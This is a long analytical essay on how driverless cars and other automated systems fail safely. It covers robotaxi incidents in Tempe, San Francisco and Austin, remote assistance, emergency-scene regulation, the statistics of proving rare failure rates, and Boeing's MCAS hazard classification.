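A stop may also harm people the car's sensors never detect. If one stop in 1,000 blocks an ambulance on an urgent call, and the delay raises the patient's chance of dying by one percentage point, this adds one in 100,000 to q. The car can't observe the patient, so designers have to allow for this harm in advance.

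### Braking late in Tempe, pulling over in San Francisco

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's engineers had wanted to prevent the car from braking hard for something harmless. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), they had programmed the software to delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second the software would check the hazard and the human operator could take over. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, while the operator was looking away from the road.

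At 64 km/h, a car travels about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared over that distance, it slows to about 15 km/h, ignoring the brakes' response time. If it waits a second before braking, it hits a person 21 metres ahead at about 59 km/h.

Uber's engineers added the delay because a driver behind may hit a car that brakes without cause. But a fixed delay doesn't vary with the severity of the possible collision. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and failing to brake for a real one kills someone half the time. Driving on after an alarm then has a one-in-20 chance of killing someone. Hard braking is plainly less deadly than that, so waiting isn't justified.

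In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet under the car during its fallback manoeuvre. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. Cruise told federal regulators that its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and then tried to pull over out of traffic. According to Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns*, Cruise later had to pay a $500,000 fine for leaving the dragging out of its incident report.

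Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, and it would have been sensible after a light side collision. With a person under the car, staying still was much safer. Designers could have the car wait after any collision until someone has checked around it, though this would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily. At city speeds, a blocked lane does little harm compared with an injury like this one.

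### Remote assistance

When a robotaxi can't decide what to do, it usually sends a request to a person in a control centre. In remote assistance, that person gives information or advice and the car continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a radio link. Waymo uses remote assistance.

A driverless car can be left without a working fallback. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a construction site its software can't handle, so a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer help, and the software is in conditions it wasn't designed for. The car might hit a worker or brake so hard that another vehicle runs into it. The researchers would allow remote operation only where a dedicated system on board could still bring the car to an adequate stop without the connection.

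The person who answers a car's request for help can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked for advice. According to a preliminary NTSB report described by The Texas Tribune (2026), an assistant wrongly told it that it could proceed, and the car illegally passed the bus. Asking for help led the car to do something more dangerous than waiting. A company therefore needs to know how often its assistants make mistakes, as well as how quickly they answer.

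Outsiders can't check either figure. Seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward Markey (2026) how often their remote assistants intervene. He found that standards for the assistants' qualifications and for connection delays varied widely. He also accepted that remote assistance isn't inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

Some requests end in a 911 call. Company rules often require the assistant to make one if a sleeping passenger doesn't respond to the assistant's voice, whereas a taxi driver would shake the passenger's shoulder. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). If the assistant can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack, yet only about 3% of these calls end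 with the passenger going to hospital. The rest resemble spurious trips at a plant, except that the city bears much of the burden.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sharp rise in confirmation requests created a backlog, so some cars waited longer than usual and added to the congestion.

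More than 60 of the remaining cars had to move before traffic could pass, and some had blocked emergency crews. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters that he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

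If each of the 60 cars had stalled at a dark signal, about one in 120 attempted crossings would have left a car stuck. That rate would be a minor nuisance with a single car, but across a large fleet it produced dozens of obstructions in one evening.

The backlog may not be the whole explanation. Several experts suspected that the blackout had also interrupted the mobile networks that connect the cars to the control centre. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, adds that assistants may have reached the cars but the software rejected every action they recommended. Smith presents both ideas as speculation. Each problem would need a different remedy. More assistants would shorten a queue but would not help a car that has lost its connection.

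Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. It has since started giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the danger from waiting but removes a check on the software's judgement. Whether the change improves safety depends on how often an assistant's answer used to prevent a mistake.

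### Why a fleet-wide stop is different

When one car stops, an assistant can usually answer within moments, and traffic can go around the car. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and 20 assistants each take a minute per request, the assistants can handle 1,200 requests an hour, so the cars rarely wait long. But when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, they compete for the same assistants.

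If a blackout makes each moving car send three requests an hour, the queue grows until 600 cars are standing still. The other 400 then send 1,200 requests an hour, which is the most that can be answered. Each stalled car waits about 30 minutes. Tripling the requests from each moving car is therefore enough to stop more than half the fleet. Smith warns that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays even longer.

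Stopped cars can also block one another, as some did in San Francisco. An assistant may then have to release them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system handles each car separately. Towing is slow, and tow-truck operators spent hours removing Waymos.

The danger to an ambulance grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Suppose an ambulance can take any of three routes, each with a 1% chance of being blocked. If the blockages are independent, the chance that all three routes are blocked is one in a million. If a common failure raises the chance on each route to 30%, the chance that all three are blocked rises to 2.7%, which is 27,000 times as high. An event that stops the cars, such as an earthquake, may also injure people.

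Many driverless cars can stop at once even without a natural disaster. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. The threshold for a single car doesn't account for this shared danger unless designers let q rise with the number of cars already stopped. As the queue lengthens, a company could have its software require a larger p before requesting help. It could also have each car move to the kerb before sending the request, if the car can do so safely.

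### Robotaxis at emergency scenes in Austin

Just before 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in Austin's nightlife district, killing three people and injuring 15. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it to a nearby garage within two minutes of arriving.

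The Austin Chronicle describes a longer blockage a few streets away. Four or five Waymos were in a corridor that firefighters had set up for ambulances, and ambulances were queuing behind them. Police and fire crews gave hand signals for several minutes, while the traffic light went through several cycles, but the cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

The next day Robert Luckritz, the head of the county's emergency medical services, said that crews had arrived within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the incident had affected patient outcomes (CBS News, *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). In the Chronicle's account, officials gave this assurance about the car on Nueces Street, not the later blockage. Those patients were already receiving care, so their outcomes are weak evidence about a future blockage, which may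 delay the first ambulance to arrive.

Waymo replied that the car on Nueces Street had been on its way to collect a passenger and had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the road. If so, it may not have been in a minimal risk condition. The distinction matters to engineers because choosing a better place to stop wouldn't help a car that is still trying to turn around. Austin police say that driverless cars have had trouble following people who direct traffic since July 2023, and that the cars obey traffic signals more reliably than they obey officers.

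The city also tries to keep the cars away from emergencies. Its dispatch system automatically emails the companies, and the city expects them to exclude their cars from the area within 1,000 feet for an hour, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, a city official's presentation (Bray, 2025). On the night of the shooting, the exclusion zone was much smaller and took effect slowly.

*Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2023) reported that in September 2023 five Cruise cars got stuck at an Austin junction that the city had closed so that people could leave a concert venue. Responders were able to steer the cars out by hand after calling the company. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. No simple rule about stopping covers all these cases, because a car that enters a fire scene should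 have stopped earlier, while one in an ambulance corridor should keep moving.

### Incident counts without exposure

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) gather 11 reports from news stories, public hearings and court papers, five of them from a single hearing. Seven of the reports concern vehicles that stopped in a bad place or blocked others. These include about ten robotaxis that stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, cars that pulled over during severe weather in Austin and partly blocked a ramp, and a food-delivery robot. The other four include a car that drove away from police and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian.

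This collection is good evidence that stopping can cause harm, but it gives no figure for how often that happens. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise uniforms, gestures and spoken instructions. That might have cleared the corridor in Austin, although the software would also have to distinguish a police officer from someone in a reflective vest pretending to be one.

Austin keeps a larger record, a public database of events since 2023 that held 230 reports in early March 2026 and 248 by the end of April. City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains that staff compile reports from city departments and residents' calls without validating them, and that the database may miss events. The Austin American-Statesman, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*, found that cars had blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of the incidents up to June 2026.

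In a July 2026 letter to developers of driverless cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews, but gave no counts. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a functional insufficiency and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

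None of these collections includes a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or emergency scenes encountered. If reports in a city rose from 50 to 100 a year while the cars drove three times as far, the rate per mile would have fallen by a third. For blocked ambulances, the most useful figure would be how often a driverless car comes near a crew at work. Twenty blockages would be alarming in 200 such encounters but might be a better record than human drivers' in 20,000. Nobody appears to record how often human drivers get in the way of crews, so there is no baseline.

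Reporting can also bias the count in either direction. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may attract news coverage when an ordinary car would not. But a crew that loses 20 seconds may find another route and never report the delay.

Crash statistics miss some of the harm a stopped car can do, because it can delay an ambulance without hitting anything. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes doesn't account for a patient who dies waiting. Still, if Waymo's comparison is right, its cars at their present mileage avoid roughly 40 crashes a year that would cause serious injury or death. Obstruction would have to do comparable harm to cancel that benefit, and the known cases fall far short. Legal Reader mentions a man who died after a Cruise car delayed his ambulance, but investigators concluded that the car was not at fault. A fleet-wide stop during an earthquake could change the balance, but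 the record so far contains no such event.

### What regulators now require

Under California rules that took effect on 1 July 2026, companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and their driverless cars must leave an area within two minutes once officials declare it closed. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news report, explains how police can act when there is no driver to fine. An officer writes a notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer must pass to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone could have been injured. The notice is not a fine, but the department can respond by restricting where the cars drive or suspending the company's permit.

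These rules would probably have helped in Austin, where crews spent several minutes on hand signals before reaching an assistant. They would help less in a blackout that cuts the connection, because the cars would never receive the order to leave. An order also can't move a car whose software finds no acceptable path, so somebody has to move it by hand, as the police officer did on Nueces Street. The robotaxi built by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox has no steering wheel or pedals, so a person can't move it in the usual way.

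Since the end of May 2026, Texas has required companies to get state authorisation before their driverless cars can carry passengers, and to give the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the cars. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents the rules as a response to cars that had blocked emergency crews. Texas cities still can't regulate the cars.

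In its letter, NHTSA called developers to meetings by the end of July and threatened enforcement against those that failed to act. The letter named no company and set no performance standard. On 30 July the agency announced a package of measures, which Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) summarises. NHTSA opened a process to update its guidance for the first time since 2017, on subjects including emergency crews and remote assistance. It also began work on a national performance standard and allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

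A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would go further than guidance by requiring a round-the-clock hotline that answers within 30 seconds. It would also let officials close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours and give the cars two minutes to comply. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum standards for how cars behave around emergency crews. The problem has continued since the letter. On 14 September, a hotel guest in Austin filmed an empty Waymo in a slow standoff with a fire engine, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*.

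Companies say training and better communication are already reducing the problem. Waymo said after the blackout that it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers, and AI Directory later put the figure above 35,000. In WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*, San Francisco's emergency department said its talks with Waymo since the outage had been productive. Training does help, since the Austin officer knew how to take over the car. But taking over a car gives emergency crews another task when they have the least time. A fire chief near Phoenix wants the companies to at least agree on one way to immobilise a car, open its doors and contact an assistant.

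### A floor under the definition

Smith has argued for four years that SAE should add a minimum standard to its definition of a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify. The standard would affect how regulators classify a car, because a level 4 system must handle its own fallback, while a level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to take over. Smith says a car is arguably level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for advice in a way that a human driver would not. This would matter in Texas, which authorises driverless operation only at levels 4 and 5.

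The best objection to a minimum standard for stops is that a bad stop is sometimes the least bad option. If a tyre bursts and the steering fails, a car may have to stop in its lane whatever the standard requires, and a rule against doing so would be pointless or dangerous. SAE already treats some emergency stops in lane as "failure mitigation", separate from a minimal risk condition. A minimum standard would therefore work better as a limit on where and how companies operate their cars than as a rule for what a car must do after a failure. Kröger and Brettin make a similar proposal, to keep cars off roads where they couldn't reach an acceptable stop.

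Suppose the floor limited the chance that a stop kills someone to one in 100,000. On the illustrative figures above, stopping on a motorway shoulder would just meet that limit, while stopping in a motorway lane would exceed it by a factor of 100. A company could then use motorways only if its cars could reach the shoulder after any likely fault, perhaps with fail-operational steering and braking. If the risk on the shoulder grew by one in a million each minute, the company would also have to get help to the car within ten minutes.

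A minimum standard that regulators apply to one car at a time would still miss the danger in San Francisco, because a single car waiting at a dark junction might pass even if 60 of them could close the streets around a hospital. Kröger and Brettin, who limit their analysis to private cars, note that a shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from the same fleet. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley want companies and local officials to plan for lost communications, overwhelmed assistants and blocked roads together. Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests that Waymo hold disaster drills with city officials at its test sites. Such drills could measure how long a stalled fleet takes to clear a road when the network is down.

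## Whether the chance of a rare fatal failure can be known

A rule that allows at most one fatal stop in 100,000 is useful only if a company can tell whether its cars meet it. Three of the four views need probabilities of this kind, while the fourth, designing to the worst outcome, relies heavily on the claim that nobody knows them. That claim fails if testing can supply the probabilities, but otherwise the other three views depend on guesses where the harm is greatest.

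### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that leaves

p ≤ 3 / n, with 95% confidence.

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, which is 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 trials. If one trial fails, this upper bound rises to about 4.7 / n, and if three fail, to about 7.8 / n. These bounds assume that the system stays the same and that the trials resemble the conditions of use.

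The expected-cost rule lets a system act while p is below c / L, the cost of the fallback divided by the loss from an error. To show this with a clean record, a developer needs

n ≥ 3L / c.

The amount of testing needed therefore grows in proportion to severity. In the earlier examples, a plant that can only spoil a batch needs 300 trials without a failure, while a car that can kill needs about 4.3 million for each kind of scene, because trials on an empty road provide little evidence about how the car handles a pedestrian behind a van.

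The chance of a rare failure is easiest to measure in a game-playing program, because a fault does no more harm than losing a game and developers can count how often it happens. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games, enough to show that a fault which never appeared in them occurs in fewer than about one game in 1.6 million.

### The miles and hours required

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (*Driving to Safety*, RAND, 2016) calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

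Estimating the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. An estimate within 20% would require about 96 observed deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A car five times as safe would need five times the distance, so safety becomes harder to measure as cars improve. Injuries are far easier to test because there are 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. About 4 million miles without one would show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

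Aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Confirming that rate by flight testing would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours, so flight tests cannot confirm that an aircraft meets the limit.

### Why software is hard to test

Engineers can run thousands of relays until some wear out, then calculate how often a system built from them will fail. That doesn't work for software, because its faults come from its design rather than from wear. Testing software long enough to show that it meets the strictest limits on failure rates would take an enormous amount of time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers several ways to avoid this testing time and finds that none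 works for those limits.

Developers could fix each fault they find and project the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli of NASA extended that trend to a flight-control program that runs ten times a second and whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. They calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

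*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testing first finds the faults that often cause failures, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also add a new fault, so evidence from before the repair does not fully apply afterwards.

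Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could establish independence at the strictest reliability levels. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

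They also calculate what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no knowledge of the system. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that developers can test quickly. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, developers could expect to test it to the 10⁻⁹ level in about 1.3 years. This exception suits a plant's shutdown function much better than a car. At a tenth of a second each, three billion simulated emergencies would take 1,000 computers less than four days.

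In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have moved the limits of what testing can show. The remaining doubt is whether the simulated plant is realistic and whether the software that marks each answer right or wrong does so correctly. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the marking software misses a whole class of failures, billions of extra tests will not remove that chance.

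Engineers disagree about what to do with claims that nobody can test. Ladkin (2005) would give them up. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that British companies need figures to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that such figures are possible in at least one meaningful case. The two positions are compatible because the difficulty of testing a claim depends on the target failure rate. Showing that the reactor's shutdown function meets its target of no more than 2 failures in 1,000 takes 1,500 tests without a failure.

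### Adding what the assessor already believes

Testing is rarely the only evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference combines a clean record with an assessor's earlier confidence in the system, but asks the assessor to commit to very little. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a target B. The method assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement, placing all of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above B. After n clean miles, the confidence that the target is met is at least

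θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Bn)].

Let B be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that.

| Confidence before testing | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

An assessor who begins 90% confident that a car meets the target needs little more than a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles, while one who begins at 50% needs slightly more than RAND's figure. The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, which must itself be supported by evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a developer whose past n products all met their target. For an assessor who starts from ignorance, the chance that the next product will too is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Nine successes would justify about 91% confidence, provided the tenth product is similar to the others. No company has built nine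 generations of driverless car and shown that each met such a target. For aviation's limit, even an assessor who begins at 90% needs about 830 million hours.

Simple software allows a stronger starting point, because an assessor may have grounds to believe that it contains no faults. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good development practice is evidence that software has no faults, rather than evidence of a particular failure rate. If an assessor is 99% sure that a shutdown program is faultless, its chance of ever failing through a design fault is at most 1%, however long it runs. An assessor cannot have this confidence in a learned vision model, because ordinary tests already reveal its errors.

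### Simulating rare events more often

Developers can save time by making a simulator produce dangerous scenes far more often than they occur on the road, then correcting for the difference. If scene x has probability Pr(x) on the road and Q(x) in the simulator, they weight each failure in that scene by Pr(x) / Q(x).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits 1% of such pedestrians and nobody else, which makes one collision in ten million trips. An ordinary simulation would need about a billion trips to produce 100 collisions. If the pedestrian appears in half the runs, about 20,000 runs will produce as many. Each collision then counts as only 1/50,000, because the pedestrian appears 50,000 times as often as on real trips. The estimate is 100 × 1/50,000 ÷ 20,000, which is again one in ten million.

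This method estimates small probabilities well if the simulator is right. The simulated pedestrian has to look real enough to confuse the car's cameras as a real one would. Developers must also know how often people step out. If they assume it happens on one trip in 100,000 and the true figure is one in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low. The estimate also leaves out any scene missing from the simulator, even one that would kill many people.

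### Milder crashes as a substitute for deaths

A company can also estimate deaths from injuries. Human driving causes about 71 reported injuries for every death. If driverless cars' crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would mean 82% fewer deaths as well.

Milder crashes can help us estimate the risk of fatal ones, partly because luck often decides how a crash ends. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that drove onto a freeway by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in a lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. The same crash could easily have killed them, so counting only deaths would leave out useful evidence.

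But Waymos and human drivers have very different mixes of crashes. On Waymo's figures, about half of its injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Understanding AI examined 78 of the company's more serious crashes and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48. If such crashes are less deadly than most, Waymo may have reduced deaths by more than injuries. However, the injury count mostly measures how often other people hit Waymos. It is weaker evidence about how often the software would miss a pedestrian, and almost no evidence about the chance of a fault that affects the whole fleet at once.

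### What the driverless record shows so far

Waymo alone has now reached the distance in RAND's calculation. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts its recent pace at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would have driven roughly 320 million miles by the end of September.

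People died in crashes during those miles. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos and says the company did not appear to be at fault in any of them. One was a collision in San Francisco with at least five other vehicles. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. In Dallas, another car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

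The conclusion depends on which deaths count.

| Deaths counted | Number | Upper bound per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Every fatal crash involving a Waymo | 3 | 2.4 |
| Only those Waymo appears to have caused | 0 | 0.94 |

The first bound is well above the national human rate of 1.09, so by that measure the record can't show that Waymo is safer. That comparison is tilted against Waymo, though, because the national rate counts a death once even if six vehicles were involved. The second bound is just below the national rate, but it relies on early judgements about fault. The national rate is also an easy benchmark for a city taxi to beat, because it includes drivers on fast rural roads and motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the average rate per mile.

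Waymo's record on serious injuries implies that it may well be much safer than the second bound suggests. To show from deaths alone that its rate of causing them is 80% below the human rate, Waymo would need about 1.4 billion miles without causing a death. That would take about five more years at the present pace.

### Software updates and new places

Both bounds treat all those miles as trials of one system in one set of conditions. Rueß and Burton list software updates and changing operating conditions among the sources of complexity and uncertainty that make AI systems hard to assure. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every eight weeks. At 4 million miles a week, each release would drive 32 million miles, and a record with no deaths would bound its death rate at only 9.4 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human rate. Earlier miles are still evidence if the releases are similar,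 but how much weight to give them is a judgement, like the assessor's initial confidence.

There is just as little evidence for a new city. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. Even with no deaths, that distance alone would only show that the death rate was below about 35 per 100 million miles, which is 32 times the human rate. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company operates in 15 metropolitan areas. Its published crash comparison covers only five.

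Waymo's freeway service shows that an update can fail to solve a known problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company stopped freeway service in May 2026 after its cars tried to drive through construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. Three of its cars later entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. On 11 November the state barred Waymo from freeways, calling its operation there an "imminent hazard". The construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, so regulators acted on warning signs rather than waiting for enough data to estimate a death rate.

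If a fault spreads through an update, each update counts as one trial, however many miles the vehicles drive. A company that issues one update a month would need 3,000 clean updates, which would take 250 years, to show that the chance of a disastrous one is below one in 1,000.

### Limiting severity instead

A designer who can't establish the failure probability p can still reduce the severity L. The required number of clean trials is 3L / c, so making the worst outcome a tenth as severe cuts the testing to a tenth. Engineers can often confirm a built-in limit on severity by checking a physical property of the system instead of waiting for failures.

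Suppose a learned program controls the feed to a vessel that can withstand 12 bar. A trial would have to run for 30,000 years without a burst to show that the program bursts the vessel less than once in 10,000 years. If the feed is the only source of pressure, engineers can instead fit a pump that can't deliver more than 10 bar, and test it in an afternoon. The program can still spoil a batch, but its commands can't burst the vessel. Its remaining errors are mild enough to measure by ordinary testing.

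A car's energy of motion is proportional to the square of its speed, so slowing from 50 to 30 km/h leaves 36% of the energy and shortens the stopping distance. This protection is less complete than in the pump example, because a car can still kill at 30 km/h, and driving that slowly on a motorway would endanger others. A speed limit therefore works best together with a limit on where the car may go, such as California's freeway restriction, which removes the fastest crashes while Waymo continues on surface streets. The restriction makes trips longer, and some passengers may switch to human drivers.

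Designers can also limit what a program can do on its own. A plant can let it change a temperature setting by at most one degree an hour, or let it only recommend changes to an operator.

These limits must not depend on the program they restrain. A speed limit inside the driving software could fail along with the rest of the software, whereas a separate mechanical governor has parts whose failure rates engineers can measure. Each limit also covers only the hazard its designers anticipated. The pump prevents a burst caused by overfeeding, but if an impurity makes the contents react and produce gas, the pressure can exceed 12 bar even with the pump switched off.

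## Whether severity can be judged before deployment

Every method that relies on severity needs someone to judge, before the system goes into use, how bad a malfunction could be. A pump that can't exceed 10 bar, for example, protects a plant only if its designers knew that overfeeding was a danger. Boeing misjudged how severe a malfunction could be in one function of its 737 MAX airliner, and 346 people died in two crashes. Its engineers put the function's failure in too mild a class even though the function was conventional, fixed-rule automation without AI and they could read every line of its software.

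### How Boeing classed a hazard on the 737 MAX

The MAX's new engines tend to push the nose up when it is already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail. MCAS works only when a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, called the angle of attack.

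When Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, they assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for, and respond within four seconds. On that assumption, a malfunction would give the crew extra work but would not bring down the aircraft. According to Indonesia's 2019 final report on the first crash, Boeing classed the hazard as "major" in normal flight, the middle of aviation's five severity classes.

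That class permitted a single sensor, because aviation's rule against single faults applies only to catastrophic failures. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, switching between them from one flight to the next. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, notes that Boeing's rating did not require redundancy.

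The risk of a crash depended heavily on whether crews reacted within those four seconds. Suppose a sensor falsely reports a high angle once in 100,000 flight hours, which just meets the limit for a major failure. If one crew in 100 then reacts too slowly and crashes, a fatal failure occurs once in ten million hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could react too slowly. To show this, Boeing would have needed to simulate about 30,000 emergencies without a slow response. An international panel of regulators later found no studies that supported the official guidance on how quickly pilots react.

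Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this test repeatedly in internal documents between 2015 and 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the company never told the FAA or MAX pilots about it, because no rule specifically required it to.

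MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees. The international panel found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment to describe the wider role. Boeing says it told regulators about the change many times.

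The 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, so MCAS's movements could add up. If pilots corrected the stabiliser while the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Two Boeing engineers came close to identifying the danger. One asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS act wrongly. The other wrote in June 2016 that a pilot fighting the system could gradually end up far out of trim, but he did not consider this a safety problem. Participants in a review meeting decided that no redesign was needed. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

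On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

The faulty sensors had also caused false speed and altitude readings and set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Sumwalt chaired the NTSB at the time, and the agency took part in both investigations. Some critics blamed the airlines for poor maintenance or inexperienced crews. Even if they were right, the hazard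 class also had to hold for ordinary maintenance and slow crews, because Boeing was selling the aircraft to airlines around the world.

### The redesigned fallback

US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. FAA (2020) describes the changes it required before flights resumed. MCAS now compares both sensors, so one faulty sensor can no longer trigger it. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. Pilots also received new procedures and training.

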